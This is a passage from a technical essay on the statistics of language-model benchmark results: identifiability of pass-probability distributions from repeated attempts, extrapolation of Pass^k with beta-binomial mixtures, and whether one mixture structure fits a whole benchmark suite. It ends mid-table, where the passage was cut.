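The kth *moment* of θ is the average of θᵏ across items. The first moment is the pass rate, and the first two give the variance of θ and therefore ρ. The kth moment is also Pass^k, because an item passes all k independent attempts with probability θᵏ.

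An evaluator who runs K attempts per item can estimate the first K moments directly. To estimate Pass^2, for example, the evaluator finds the share of pairs of attempts on each item in which both passed. An item with four passes out of five has ten pairs, and both attempts passed in six of them. Averaging these shares over the items gives an unbiased estimate. Five attempts per item are too few to estimate Pass^6 this way, because the method would need groups of six attempts on the same item.

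With K attempts per item, the results contain information only about the first K moments of θ, an item's pass probability. The probability of y passes is the average of (K choose y)θʸ(1 − θ)ᴷ⁻ʸ, which expands into powers of θ no higher than K. If two distributions of θ have the same first K moments, each count is equally likely under both, and no number of items can distinguish them. With one attempt per item, for instance, raising θ in half the items and lowering it equally in the other half does not change the distribution of results, as *Strong identifiability and parameter learning in regression with heterogeneous response* (2022) points out.

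A mixture of J binomials has 2J − 1 unknowns: J success probabilities and J − 1 free mixing proportions. K attempts per item give K moments, so determining the unknowns requires at least 2J − 1 attempts, and that many is also sufficient. Teicher reported results on finite mixtures of binomials in *Identifiability of Finite Mixtures* (1963), and *On The Identifiability of Mixture Models from Grouped Samples* (2015) credits Blischke's 1964 paper with showing that the condition is necessary and sufficient. Later work extended the rule to outcomes with more than two grades, according to *Generalized Identifiability Bounds for Mixture Models with Grouped Samples* (2022).

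For two subpopulations, the success probabilities can be calculated by hand from the first three moments, m₁, m₂ and m₃. They are the solutions of x² − ax + b = 0, where a = (m₃ − m₁m₂)/(m₂ − m₁²) and b = am₁ − m₂. For example, moments of 0.5, 0.41 and 0.365 give a = 1 and b = 0.09, so the success probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1. In *Moment Estimators for the Parameters of a Mixture of Two Binomial Distributions*, Blischke (1962) derived estimators based on moments and showed that they become fully efficient as the number of attempts per item grows.

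Without the third moment, the equations have many solutions. For example, a benchmark with half its items at a pass probability of 0.9 and half at 0.1 has the same first two moments as one with 40% of its items at 0.99 and 60% at 0.173. With two attempts per item, both benchmarks have 41% of items passing twice, 41% failing twice and 18% passing once. A third attempt distinguishes them, because items with exactly two passes out of three make up 13.5% of the first benchmark and 5.7% of the second. About 80 items would usually be enough to tell the two apart.

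*Mixtures of Experts Models* (2018) uses two simulated datasets to show the problem, each with 500 attempts on items from two subpopulations with success probabilities of 0.27 and 0.82. With five attempts on each of 100 items, the plausible pairs of probabilities clustered around the true pair. With two attempts on each of 250 items, they spread along a long curve of pairs that fit the data equally well, and adding more items would not have shortened it.

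The table shows what can be learned from different numbers of attempts per item. The last column is for a benchmark on which θ follows a beta distribution with a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 0.16. It gives the lowest and highest values of Pass^20 possible for any distribution with the same first K moments as this one, so the range would remain even with unlimited items.

| Attempts per item (K) | What the results can determine | Possible values of Pass^20 |
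|---|---|---|
| 1 | The pass rate | 0% to 50% |
| 2 | Also ρ, and so a single beta distribution | 1% to 39% |
| 3 | Two subpopulations with one success probability each | 6% to 32% |
| 5 | Three such subpopulations, or two beta-distributed ones with the same ρ | 16% to 25% |

Detecting subpopulations takes more attempts per item if θ can vary within them. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* proves that a mixture of two beta-binomials with the same unknown ρ needs at least four attempts per item. Four can still leave two different solutions, but five are enough for almost all parameter values. If the evaluator knows which subpopulation some of the items belong to, two are enough. Mixture Link with two subpopulations and no covariates has three unknowns (p, one mixing proportion and κ), so it needs at least three attempts.

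### How many items it takes

These limits assume unlimited items. With a finite number, it can be hard to tell even whether items differ at all. For an 80% chance of detecting a small ρ with a one-sided test at the 5% level, an evaluator needs roughly 12/(K(K − 1)ρ²) items. The formula also works fairly well for larger values. If ρ is 0.4, as on many benchmarks, two attempts on about 40 items are enough. For the Saxon families in the first section, with ρ = 0.012 and eight children each, it takes roughly 1,500 families.

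Similar subpopulations are much harder to detect than distinct ones. If half the items have θ = 0.55 and half have θ = 0.45, ρ is only 0.01. Detecting it takes more than 6,000 items with five attempts each, but fewer than 400 with 20 attempts each. The second design uses about a quarter as many attempts in total. The advice for estimating generalized accuracy is the opposite, because a fixed number of attempts gives the most precise estimate when each one uses a new item.

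### Same standard error, different Pass^20

The worked example in the second section had half its items at θ = 0.9 and half at θ = 0.1. A beta distribution with both shape parameters equal to 0.281 has the same mean and ρ (0.64). So does a *logit-normal* distribution, in which the log-odds of θ are normally distributed (here with a standard deviation of about 4). With ten attempts on each of 100 items, the standard error for generalized accuracy is therefore 4.1 points in all three cases.

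The chance of passing every attempt is another matter:

| Attempts (k) | Pass^k, two subpopulations | Pass^k, beta | Pass^k, logit-normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | 36.5% | 36.5% | 36.5% |
| 10 | 17% | 26% | 25% |
| 20 | 6% | 21% | 20% |
| 60 | 0.1% | 16% | 14% |

Under the beta distribution, about 15% of items have θ above 0.99 and will usually pass 20 attempts in a row, whereas no item is that easy in the two-subpopulation case. All three distributions are symmetric, so their third moments are also equal, and even three attempts per item could not distinguish them. With five attempts, the difference appears in the share of items with two or three passes, which is 8% with two subpopulations and 16% with the beta distribution.

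The shape of the distribution therefore has little effect on the interval around a pass rate, at least when the evaluator computes that interval from item averages. But it can largely determine any estimate extrapolated to more attempts than were run.

Simulations by the UK AI Security Institute support the first part of this. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes software that ends an evaluation once its interval is narrow enough, and compares logit-normal and beta-binomial models for this use. The data were simulated from a beta-binomial with ρ = 0.09, with ten attempts on each of 20, 50 or 100 items. For true pass rates between 10% and 90%, the two models' 94% intervals had the same average width, 7.0 points, and almost the same coverage, 80% and 81%.

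Coverage of 80% is poor for a 94% interval. Pilditch attributes the shortfall to small samples and to the indirect way the models estimate the population mean, but the likely reason is that the software's intervals are for benchmark accuracy and the simulation checked them against generalized accuracy. The same-items formula from the second section predicts intervals 7.1 points wide that contain generalized accuracy 82% of the time, very close to the results. An interval for generalized accuracy would have to be about 10 points wide to reach 94% coverage. Confusing the two targets did far more harm here than choosing the wrong curve could have.

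### Extrapolating from five attempts

Extrapolation is useful when a system has to work many times in a row and each attempt is expensive. In *Few Trials, Many Metrics*, Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita (2026) test how well a mixture of beta distributions extrapolates. They assume that θ comes from a mixture of H beta distributions, each with its own weight and two shape parameters, and fit the mixture to the pass counts by maximum likelihood. They try H from 1 to 4 and keep the value with the lowest BIC.

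The fitted model gives Pass^k for any k. With one component it is a simple product:

Pass^k = α/(α + β) × (α + 1)/(α + β + 1) × … × (α + k − 1)/(α + β + k − 1)

With several components, the chance that all k attempts succeed is the weighted average of the components' products. Pass@k is one minus the chance that all k attempts fail, which is found by replacing α with β in the numerators. The researchers also report AUC@k, the average of Pass@1 to Pass@k.

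Their data cover 104 groups, each one model on one benchmark, with 80 attempts per task. (A separate experiment applies the method to prompts instead of tasks.) They fitted the mixture to a random subset of the attempts and compared its estimates with direct estimates from all 80. The simplest alternative is a plug-in estimate, which treats each task's observed pass rate as its true θ. This makes Pass^60 far too high. For example, a task with θ = 0.9 passes five attempts out of five 59% of the time. The plug-in estimate of its chance of passing 60 in a row is then 100%, when the real chance is 0.2%.

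The table shows the average error, in percentage points, when the researchers used five attempts to estimate Pass^60 and AUC@60:

| Data | Tasks per benchmark | Plug-in error | Beta mixture error | Groups where the mixture was better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four mathematics contests, 20 models | 30 | 12.9 | 4.8 | 96% |
| Five mathematics contests, 4 models | 30–53 | 14.8 | 6.6 | 95% |
| Science and other graduate-level questions (SuperGPQA), 4 models | 3,600 | 13.7 | 1.4 | 100% |

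Mixing contributes little to the improvement. With five attempts, BIC selected a single component in every SuperGPQA fit, making the model an ordinary beta-binomial. Across all datasets and numbers of attempts, BIC selected one component in 95% of fits and never selected four. A second component became common only on SuperGPQA, where 75% of the fits with 35 or more attempts had at least two. Five attempts could not have determined more than two components, because a mixture of H beta distributions has 3H − 1 parameters and the distribution of scores over five attempts has only five free probabilities.

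A low BIC for one component doesn't show that θ follows one smooth curve, especially with 30 tasks. BIC adds log(30), or 3.4, for each parameter, and a second beta component adds three parameters, so it has to improve the fit by 10.2 points. Suppose half of 30 tasks had θ = 0.9 and half had θ = 0.1, with five attempts each. Having the wrong shape would worsen the single beta distribution's fit by only about 3 points on average, so BIC would usually still favour it. The evaluator would then estimate Pass^60 at about 14% when the true value is 0.1%. The small errors in the table suggest that θ on these benchmarks is much closer to a beta distribution than to two clusters, but an evaluator can't assume the same for other kinds of task.

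If K is at least k, the evaluator can count successful sets of k attempts directly, as in the example with pairs, without a model. On the four mathematics contests, direct counting had an average error of 1.0 points for Pass^k, compared with 1.9 for the mixture. It was also more accurate on the other two datasets and for the other two measures. The comparison slightly favors direct counting because the reference values include the same attempts, but direct counting also makes fewer assumptions. Tironi and colleagues recommend it whenever there are enough attempts.

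For AUC@60, the plug-in estimate became more accurate than the mixture at about 40 attempts per task. For Pass^60, the mixture with 10 attempts was about as accurate as the plug-in estimate with 30. For the median group, the mixture needed 15 attempts per task to come within 3 points of the reference, and the plug-in estimate needed 35.

On AIME 2025, which has 30 problems, five attempts per problem gave 95% intervals that averaged 25 points wide for Pass@60, 27 for AUC@60 and 30 for Pass^60. All 60 intervals, three for each of 20 models, contained the reference value. They should contain it more than 95% of the time, because they allow for a new draw of problems while the reference comes from the same 30. They are also wide enough to contain the reference value even when the estimated shape is badly wrong. For example, a 30-point interval around the mistaken estimate of 14% would still include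 0.1%.

Evaluators who only want to rank models can avoid extrapolation. Hariri, Samandar and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Pass@k*, recommend ranking by the average pass rate, or by a Bayesian estimate that gives the same order. On HMMT, another mathematics contest, that ranking settled after about 44 attempts per problem on average, while rankings by Pass@k took about 70. But ranking by average doesn't show how often a model succeeds 20 times in a row, which can differ greatly between models with the same pass rate.

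### When one smooth curve is not enough

Models of how panels of language-model judges perform often seem to need two subpopulations of questions. *Efficient MAP Estimation of LLM Judgment Performance with Prior Transfer* (Qu, Choi and colleagues, 2025) counted how many of 11 judges were right about each question, using panels based on Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4. The counts had two peaks, one near all wrong and one near all right, while a binomial with the same average accuracy has a single peak between them. The error rate of majority votes also stayed about the same as the panel grew, although the binomial predicts steady improvement, because adding judges doesn't help with a question that most of them get wrong.

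Qu and colleagues fit the counts well with a mixture of two beta-binomials, one for easy questions and one for hard ones, but they compare it only with the binomial. A single beta distribution can have peaks at both ends when both its shape parameters are below 1, so two peaks at the extremes don't prove there are two subpopulations. A single beta distribution can't produce two separate humps away from the ends, such as clusters at 0.1 and 0.9, or a hump in the middle plus a group of items that always fail.

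Anaya-Izquierdo and Marriott (2007), in *Local mixture models of exponential families*, simulated counts from two well-separated binomials. They found that methods with one extra parameter for the spread, a category that includes the beta-binomial, described the data inadequately. Their own model, which adds a correction to a binomial for each higher moment of θ, needed moments up to the sixth to fit well. They consider one extra parameter sufficient when the variation is moderate. Very flexible models have a different weakness, because changing a single count out of 50 noticeably altered the shape of their likelihood.

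### Troubles in fitting

Label switching happens because swapping the names of two subpopulations, along with their parameters, leaves the likelihood unchanged. During a long Markov chain Monte Carlo run, "subpopulation 1" may have θ = 0.9 half the time and 0.1 the other half, so its average is 0.5, which describes neither subpopulation. The overall pass rate and Pass^k are unaffected because they don't depend on the names. An analyst who wants to describe the subpopulations can sort each draw by success probability, or group similar draws with a clustering algorithm, as *Mixtures of Experts Models* does. Sorting by mixing proportion works poorly when the subpopulations are about the same size.

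A related problem affects mixtures of regressions, and relabelling doesn't fix it. Suppose an evaluator tests one set of items without a search tool and finds two equal-sized groups with pass rates of 0.9 and 0.1, then tests a different set with the tool and finds equal-sized groups at 0.95 and 0.3. The tool may have helped both groups a little, or it may have raised the hard items from 0.1 to 0.95 and lowered the easy ones from 0.9 to 0.3. Both explanations fit the data equally well because nothing links the groups in one condition to those in the other. *Mixtures of Experts Models* shows that this can happen with any yes/no covariate, and that a third level of the covariate can resolve it. An evaluator can more easily resolve it by running the same items with and without the tool. The overall pass rate rises from 50% to 62.5% under either explanation, so if the evaluator needs only the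 mean, a model like Mixture Link, which puts its regression on the overall mean, avoids the ambiguity.

When two fitted components nearly coincide, or one has a tiny weight, the data barely constrain the parameters that separate them. Tironi and colleagues warn that their interval formula, which depends on the curvature of the likelihood, can then become numerically unstable. The formula also assumes that the number of components is known, although that number was chosen from the same data using BIC. *Moment Matrices* (Lindsay, 1989) showed that each dataset has its own upper limit on the number of subpopulations an analyst can estimate from its moments. Fitting more components than the data support usually produces duplicates or empty ones. It is safer to start with one component and add another only if it improves predictions.

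Pilditch found that the beta-binomial and logit-normal models gave identical intervals, but the beta-binomial's sampler produced far more *divergences*, which are warnings that it may have missed part of the posterior. It produced 120 times as many as the logit-normal's for pass rates from 10% to 90%, and 192 times as many at 5% and 95%. At exactly 0% or 100%, the beta-binomial had 73,646 divergences and the logit-normal had 8. In the worst case, 4,000 draws from the beta-binomial contained as much information as seven independent ones, whereas the logit-normal always had the equivalent of more than 3,700. This is a reason to prefer the logit-normal for Bayesian fits, though maximum likelihood doesn't need a sampler. Neither model's intervals included a true rate of exactly 0% or 100% in any run.

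### Checking the fitted shape

A *posterior predictive check* simulates new datasets from the fitted model and compares them with the real one. The analyst should compare a feature that the model could get wrong. Almost any model will reproduce the pass rate, so the share of items with two or three passes out of five is a better choice. That share would be 8% with the two subpopulations described earlier, but it would average 16% in datasets simulated from a matching beta distribution.

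These checks tend to be too lenient because they use the same data to fit the model and to test it. Tesso and Vehtari (2026), in *LOO-PIT predictive model checking*, study an alternative that leaves out one observation at a time and finds where it falls in the distribution predicted from the rest. If the model is right, these positions should be spread almost evenly between 0 and 1. But the positions aren't independent, because the predictions share nearly all their data, so standard tests of evenness reject bad models too rarely. Tesso and Vehtari provide tests that account for this dependence, including one for discrete outcomes such as pass counts.

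The quantile residuals from the previous section need a random step when the data are counts, because counts can take only a few values. *Randomized quantile residuals* spread each count over the range of probability it occupies. Under the beta distribution with shape parameters of 0.281, an item has a 68.5% chance of fewer than five passes in five attempts. For an item with five passes, the analyst draws a random number between 0.685 and 1, say 0.80, and converts it to the matching value of a standard normal distribution, 0.84. The random draws add noise, so repeating them several times is best.

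With K attempts per item, the counts can test only the first K moments of the distribution. For the beta distribution in the example, five attempts per item cannot distinguish between values of Pass^60 from 3% to 25%, even with unlimited items. An evaluator who wants to report Pass^60 from five attempts should therefore run 60 or more attempts on a random subset of the items and check the prediction against the results.

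## Can one set of mixing proportions serve a whole benchmark suite?

A benchmark suite combines tests of quite different things, such as writing code and refusing harmful requests. An evaluator fitting Mixture Link to a whole suite can give each benchmark its own term in the regression, so average pass rates can differ. The success probabilities of the subpopulations also adjust to each observation's pass rate. But the mixing proportions π, the number of subpopulations J and the spread parameter κ are the same for every observation. If one subpopulation makes up a fifth of the coding problems, one must also make up a fifth of the refusal prompts.

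The opposite arrangement, with fixed success probabilities and changing shares, seems more natural on many benchmarks. Models pass most GAIA tasks either every time or never. When a better model raises the pass rate on such a benchmark from 50% to 80%, tasks move from the failing group to the passing group, so the shares change while the success probabilities stay near 0 and 1.

### Limits on the variation

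For two subpopulations with π = (0.2, 0.8), the corner-point formulas give the lowest and highest intraclass correlation (ρ) at each pass rate. The model's ρ approaches the lowest value when κ is very large and the highest when κ is near zero.

| Overall pass rate | Lowest ρ | Highest ρ | ρ when κ = 0.125 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| 20% | 0.14 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| 50% | 0 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
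| 80% | 0.14 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| 90% | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.20 |

At a pass rate of 50%, the larger subpopulation can only have success probabilities between 0.375 and 0.625. If a language model always solves half the items in a benchmark and never solves the other half, ρ is 1, above the mixture model's limit of 0.25. With ten attempts per item, the correct design effect would be 10, but the mixture model's would be at most 3.25. Its standard error for generalized accuracy would therefore be at most 57% of the correct value.

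At 10%, the lower limit, which is exactly 0.0625, is too high. Even if every item had the same success probability of 0.1, the model would put the variance of the number of passes in ten attempts 56% above the binomial value.

Estimating π from the data helps only partly, because all the benchmarks in the suite share one estimate. Equal shares and a κ near zero would fit the half-solved coding benchmark perfectly. If a model always refuses 90% of the prompts in the refusal benchmark and never refuses the rest, ρ is again 1. But with equal shares, a 90% pass rate restricts both success probabilities to between 0.8 and 1, so ρ can't exceed 0.11.

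Sharing κ across benchmarks adds a further restriction. With two subpopulations, ρ lies a fraction 1/(1 + 2κ) of the way from its lowest value to its highest, and a shared κ makes that fraction the same for every benchmark. For example, if a coding benchmark with a 50% pass rate has ρ = 0.20, a refusal benchmark with an 80% pass rate must have ρ = 0.45 (last column of the table).

### Adding subpopulations

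Using more subpopulations relaxes these limits. With J equal shares, ρ can be as low as 0 at any pass rate p, and its upper limit is 1 − r(1 − r)/(Jp(1 − p)), where r is the fractional part of Jp. At a pass rate of 90%, the upper limit rises from 0.11 with two subpopulations to 0.44 with five and 1 with ten.

Adding subpopulations increases both the computing time and the number of attempts needed. The search for corners checks 80 candidates per observation with five subpopulations and 5,120 with ten. Raim and colleagues also had to tune their sampler by hand in some of the fits with more than two subpopulations. Without covariates, the model has J + 1 unknowns for J subpopulations, so five subpopulations require at least six attempts per item.

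A small change in the pass rate can also make ρ jump. With three equal subpopulations and κ = 1, ρ is 0.14 at a pass rate of 66% and 0.25 at 67%. This happens because the number of corners falls from six to three as the pass rate crosses two-thirds, and the effect of κ depends on the number of corners. Nothing about the items would explain the jump, yet two benchmarks on either side of it would get quite different error bars.

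### Equal pass rates, unequal variation

If benchmarks share the same π, J and κ, any two with the same pass rate must also have the same ρ. NIST reports an apparent counterexample from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. A set of language models averaged about 83% on both "Penguins in a Table", which has word problems about small tables, and "Formal Fallacies", which asks whether arguments are logically valid. Compared with Formal Fallacies, the models were more consistent on individual Penguins questions, and their performance varied more from question to question.

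For pass/fail results with the same pass rate p, these two findings are equivalent, because the two kinds of variance add up to p(1 − p) and a task with more of one has less of the other. NIST's web summary doesn't give the size of the difference. The 83% is also an average over several language models, so a particular model may have scored differently on the two tasks.

Suppose ρ is 0.7 for Penguins and 0.3 for Formal Fallacies, and fitting one shared ρ to both gives 0.5. Each task has 100 questions, with ten attempts per question. The Pass^10 figures are calculated assuming a beta distribution.

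| | Penguins (ρ = 0.7) | Formal Fallacies (ρ = 0.3) | Shared fit (ρ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard error, generalized accuracy | 3.2 points | 2.3 points | 2.8 points |
| Standard error, benchmark accuracy | 0.7 points | 1.0 points | 0.8 points |
| Pass^10 | 70% | 46% | 59% |

A 95% interval based on the shared ρ would contain generalized accuracy about 91% of the time for Penguins and 98% for Formal Fallacies. For benchmark accuracy, the interval would instead be too wide for Penguins and too narrow for Formal Fallacies. These errors are modest, but the shared estimate of Pass^10 is off by 11 to 13 points on both tasks.

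*Bank-World* (2026), a benchmark of banking tasks for AI agents, provides a case with figures. Its researchers ran several language models eight times on each of the same 25 tasks. Two of them had similar pass rates:

| Model | Tasks never passed | Passed 1–7 times | Passed all 8 times | Implied pass rate | Implied ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 6 | 19 | 0 | 38–40% | 0.35–0.44 |
| Opus | 8 | 11 | 6 | 42% | 0.60–0.64 |

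The last two columns follow from the published values of Pass^2 and Pass^4, which leave only a few possible sets of counts. Opus fails every attempt on more tasks than Gemini does, and it also passes every attempt on more tasks. With only 25 tasks, some of the gap in ρ could be due to chance. But if the two models shared a mixing structure, pass rates this close would normally give almost the same ρ, so the comparison suggests that even one benchmark may need different structures for different models.

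Wang reports similar exceptions. Distilled models, which developers train to imitate a larger model, tend to have less extreme success probabilities than other models with the same score. Some results for Llama models varied more between questions than expected, probably because faulty settings made the answers too repeatable. Sampling temperature, as noted earlier, also changes ρ. An evaluator who pools results from several sources may therefore combine different values of ρ without knowing it.

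### Better models have more two-peaked results

Wang also found that the variation in success rates across questions changes with model ability. Wang grouped models by accuracy, averaged each question's success rates within each group, and fitted a beta distribution to those averages. The evaluations included MATH500 and SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs. The sum of the two beta parameters tended to fall as accuracy rose, so the distribution of success rates became more two-peaked. For very weak models, the distribution usually had a single peak. In the extreme case, a model that guesses on a four-choice test has θ = 0.25 on every question, so ρ is 0.

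Grouping the models makes this evidence harder to interpret. If two models in a group solve different questions, their average pass rate on those questions is near the middle, even if each model always passes or always fails a given question. A single model's results are therefore probably more two-peaked than Wang's curves. Part of the trend could also arise because weak models differ more than strong ones in which questions they solve.

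Mixture Link can't reproduce a steady rise in ρ with accuracy, even with many subpopulations, because it treats passes and failures symmetrically. Swapping passes and failures turns every θ into 1 − θ and leaves π and κ unchanged, so ρ must be the same at a pass rate of 90% as at 10%. An ordinary beta-binomial regression, with one ρ for all observations, can't reproduce the trend either, but an analyst can add a second regression that lets ρ depend on the model or benchmark.

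A constant ρ may still be good enough for some purposes. In Wang's simplest theory, θ has a beta distribution with parameters p and 1 − p, so ρ is 0.5 for every model. Despite the trend, the theory predicts the noise in comparisons between models well.

### Several models answering the same items

Suites usually test many models on the same items. A question with a misleading diagram is hard for most models, so their results are correlated. Mixture Link draws the success probabilities and the subpopulation independently for each observation, so it can place an item in the easy subpopulation for one model and the hard one for another, but it cannot represent an item that is hard for every model. Giving each benchmark its own π would not solve this.

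Two models' scores on the same questions can be strongly correlated. Wang's rule of thumb is that, for two models with similar accuracy p, the difference between their scores on a question has a variance of about p(1 − p). Independent scores would give twice that variance, so the rule implies a correlation of about 0.5. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, chose 114 models so that no two had patterns of right and wrong answers correlated at 0.8 or more, and the highest remaining correlation was 0.78.

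Suppose ten models with pass rates of 50% each try the same 100 items once, and every pair has a correlation of 0.5. The errors run in opposite directions for averages and comparisons:

| Quantity | Standard error if results are independent | Correct standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Average pass rate of the ten models | 1.6 points | 3.7 points |
| Difference between two models | 7.1 points | 5.0 points |

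A 95% interval for the average that ignores the correlation would contain the true value for the wider population of items only about 60% of the time. The same problem affects the coefficient of any item feature, such as language or length. Testing more models would not help much, because even an unlimited number would leave a standard error of 3.5 points. Clustering the standard errors by item corrects the first row, and pairing the models' results corrects the second. An analyst could also add a random term for each item to Mixture Link's regression, but the model was used because its coefficients describe the overall pass rate, and they would no longer do so.

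### Alternatives to a shared structure

Analysts can relax the assumption in several ways, which differ in what they take to be common across the suite.

| Approach | What the benchmarks share | Represents items that are hard for every model? |
|---|---|---|
| Separate fits | Nothing | Not without an item term |
| Partial pooling of ρ | A distribution from which each benchmark's ρ comes | Not without an item term |
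| Mixing weights that depend on covariates | A fixed set of curves for θ | Not without an item term |
| Hierarchical Dirichlet process | A list of possible success probabilities | Not without an item term |
| Item response model | The abilities of the tested models | Yes |

Each benchmark can be fitted separately, with its own parameters and even its own type of curve. This may matter because *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) cites earlier researchers who considered an ordinary beta distribution too inflexible for success rates on individual problems and used a scaled version with a third parameter.

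Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, separately fitted nine agent benchmarks with 33 to 307 tasks each. For each benchmark, they estimated how much results vary with the model, the task and the scaffold, which is the software that gives a model its tools and manages its work. They used these variances to calculate how reliably each benchmark ranks models, on a scale from 0 to 1. Reliability ranged from 0.15 to 0.84. This wide range makes it less plausible that the benchmarks share one variance structure, although reliability also depends on how much the tested models differ in ability.

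Separate fits need enough data in every benchmark. Each of the nine benchmarks had only two or three scaffolds, too few to estimate all the scaffold effects precisely, so Hardy and colleagues also fitted one joint model to all nine. The joint model gives every task and every model its own effect, so it accounts for the correlation between models. But it uses the same variances for every benchmark, which assumes that task difficulty is equally spread within each one on the log-odds scale.

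**Partial pooling** is a compromise that estimates a separate ρ for each benchmark and pulls the estimates towards the suite's average, more strongly where data are scarce. It assumes that, before seeing the results, the analyst has no reason to expect a higher ρ from one benchmark than from another. If the analyst does have a reason, such as one benchmark being multiple-choice, they can include that feature in the model for ρ.

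In *A new Bernstein-binomial model for fitting finite discrete data with over-dispersion*, Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026) keep the subpopulations fixed and let their weights depend on covariates, the reverse of Mixture Link. The distribution of θ is a weighted sum of beta curves whose peaks are evenly spaced from 0 to 1. In the regression version, the covariates combine into one score, and the weight of curve k is proportional to exp(φₖ + γₖ × score). Better models or easier benchmarks can then have more weight on the curves that peak near 1.

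They tested it on a mathematics exam with 13 questions, fitting three regressions to 511 students and predicting the number of correct answers for another 218:

| Regression | Parameters | Log-likelihood on held-out students |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 5 | −575 |
| Beta-binomial | 6 | −516 |
| Bernstein-binomial | 16 | −507 |

Most of the improvement comes from allowing any overdispersion. The more flexible model adds 9 units, or about 4% more probability for a typical student's score. Zhao and colleagues note that the beta-binomial has a slightly better Akaike information criterion, but a held-out score already penalizes overfitting. A stronger reason for caution is that they report only one random split.

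The exam model used seven curves, which would be too few for many evaluations. With seven, the average pass rate can't exceed 87.5%, and at a pass rate of 50%, ρ can't exceed 0.61. Reaching a ρ of 0.74, the median on the LeetCode problems described earlier, takes 13 curves and, with four covariates, 28 parameters. The model is also limited by its single score, which changes the mean and the spread together, so the analyst can't set them independently for each benchmark. An evaluator with two tasks like NIST's would need to give each task its own φ values. The model also has no coefficient for a feature's effect on the overall pass rate.

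In a hierarchical Dirichlet process, all benchmarks share one open-ended list of success probabilities, but each has its own weights on that list. The coding benchmark could put half its weight on 0 and half on 1, and the refusal benchmark could put 10% on 0 and 90% on 1. Another parameter controls how far each benchmark's weights may depart from the suite's average weights, and the data influence how many entries the model uses. The approach works well for suites in which the same few levels of difficulty recur. With only two or three attempts per item, the prior would largely determine the number of subpopulations, because so few attempts reveal little about how success probabilities vary.

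**Item response models**, the simplest of which is the Rasch model, give each item its own difficulty, so the spread of θ can differ between benchmarks. Their main assumption is that results are independent once abilities and item characteristics are known. With a single ability, they also assume that whatever makes a language model good at one benchmark makes it equally good at the others.

That last assumption is often too strong. Land and Bikel collected 20,986 items from seven benchmarks, fitted item response models to 19,164 of them, and estimated each language model's ability separately on each of 32 subsets. Reward models, which developers train to score answers by human preference, did better than their average on preference tests and worse on mathematics and other factual questions. Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across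 Benchmarks*, give each model one general ability and several narrower ones. This predicted scores on new tasks better than a single ability did.

Analysts who want a pass rate from such a model have to keep the uninformative items. Land and Bikel removed 1,685 items on which every generative model gave the same answer, because these items don't help to estimate abilities. Most were items that all the models got right, and the safety subsets contained a large share of them. Leaving them out would lower the pass rate, and by more on the safety tests than elsewhere. Their uneven distribution also hints that benchmarks differ in their share of very easy items.

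### Testing the assumption

An evaluator with two attempts per item can make a first check without fitting a model, by counting the items on which the two attempts disagree. The expected share of such items is 2p(1 − p)(1 − ρ), where p is the pass rate. At a pass rate of 83%, that is 8% of items if ρ is 0.7 and 20% if it is 0.3. About 150 items in each benchmark would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference that large.

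Comparing histograms of observed pass rates is less reliable. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) points out that even tasks with identical success probabilities have different observed pass rates after a limited number of attempts. Observed pass rates will therefore vary more on a benchmark with three attempts per item than on one with 20, even if the success probabilities have the same distribution.

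A fuller test compares predictions for items that the models have not seen:

1. Split each benchmark's items at random into a training set and a held-out set. Keep all results for an item together, including those from different language models.
2. Fit one version of Mixture Link with a shared π and κ and another with separate values for each benchmark. Give both the same regression, with a term for each benchmark's average, so that differences in the mean don't pass for differences in spread.
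3. Fit a beta-binomial with a separate ρ for each benchmark, to see whether the mixture adds anything.
4. Compare the log-probability each version assigns to the held-out counts, benchmark by benchmark. Calculate the standard error of the difference from item totals, because the language models' results on an item are correlated.
5. Check how often 95% prediction intervals contain the held-out results.

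In the fourth step, the evaluator should check each benchmark as well as the suite's total, because one benchmark with thousands of items could hide poor predictions on several small ones. In the fifth, the evaluator should check averages as well as counts for single items. The true pass rate is unknown, but the evaluator can use the training items to compute a prediction interval for the average on the held-out items, as long as the interval allows for the random selection of both sets. To check intervals for the true pass rate, the evaluator can simulate data from the benchmark-specific fit, refit the shared version, and count how often its intervals contain the pass rate used to generate the data.

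An evaluator could split the data as Krumdick and colleagues did. They collected answers from 65 models to 109,564 items in 163 tasks, then repeatedly set aside ten models at random. They gave their method some of these ten models' answers, then tested its predictions both on new items from the same tasks and on tasks for which it had none of the ten models' answers. With 16 answers per model, the average error on 112 unseen tasks was below 7 percentage points. The evaluator would need to score the predictions differently, because a method can predict average accuracy well and still get the spread wrong.

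Sharing mixing proportions is most likely to help when predicting results on an entirely new benchmark, because it immediately provides an estimate of the spread there, which a benchmark-specific fit cannot do.

### Benchmarks with few items

Sharing mixing proportions across benchmarks is most useful when each benchmark is small, because small datasets give imprecise estimates of the proportions. Zhao and colleagues simulated 200 observations of 15 trials each from a mixture of four known curves. The 95% intervals for the two middle proportions were more than 80 percentage points wide on average, yet they contained the true value only 88% of the time. With 1,000 observations, coverage reached 95%, but the intervals were still about 35 points wide. Few agent benchmarks have even 200 tasks, so separate estimates for each benchmark would mostly reflect noise or the prior.

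A single ρ per benchmark is easier to estimate, and partial pooling is an attractive way to do it. Luettgau and colleagues recommend partial pooling for evaluations with fewer than 20 data points. They apply it to success rates, so a low score on one reasoning benchmark lowers the estimate for another, but the same technique works for ρ.

The smallest and largest benchmarks analysed by Hardy and colleagues, with 33 and 307 tasks, can serve as an illustration. Most of their data have one run per task, which reveals nothing about ρ, so suppose that evaluators had run several. Suppose also that the true ρ varies across benchmarks with a standard deviation of 0.10, and that a benchmark's own data estimate it with a standard error of 0.12 for 33 tasks and 0.04 for 307. If the suite's average is known well, the typical errors are:

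| Estimate of ρ | Benchmark with 33 tasks | Benchmark with 307 tasks |
|---|---|---|
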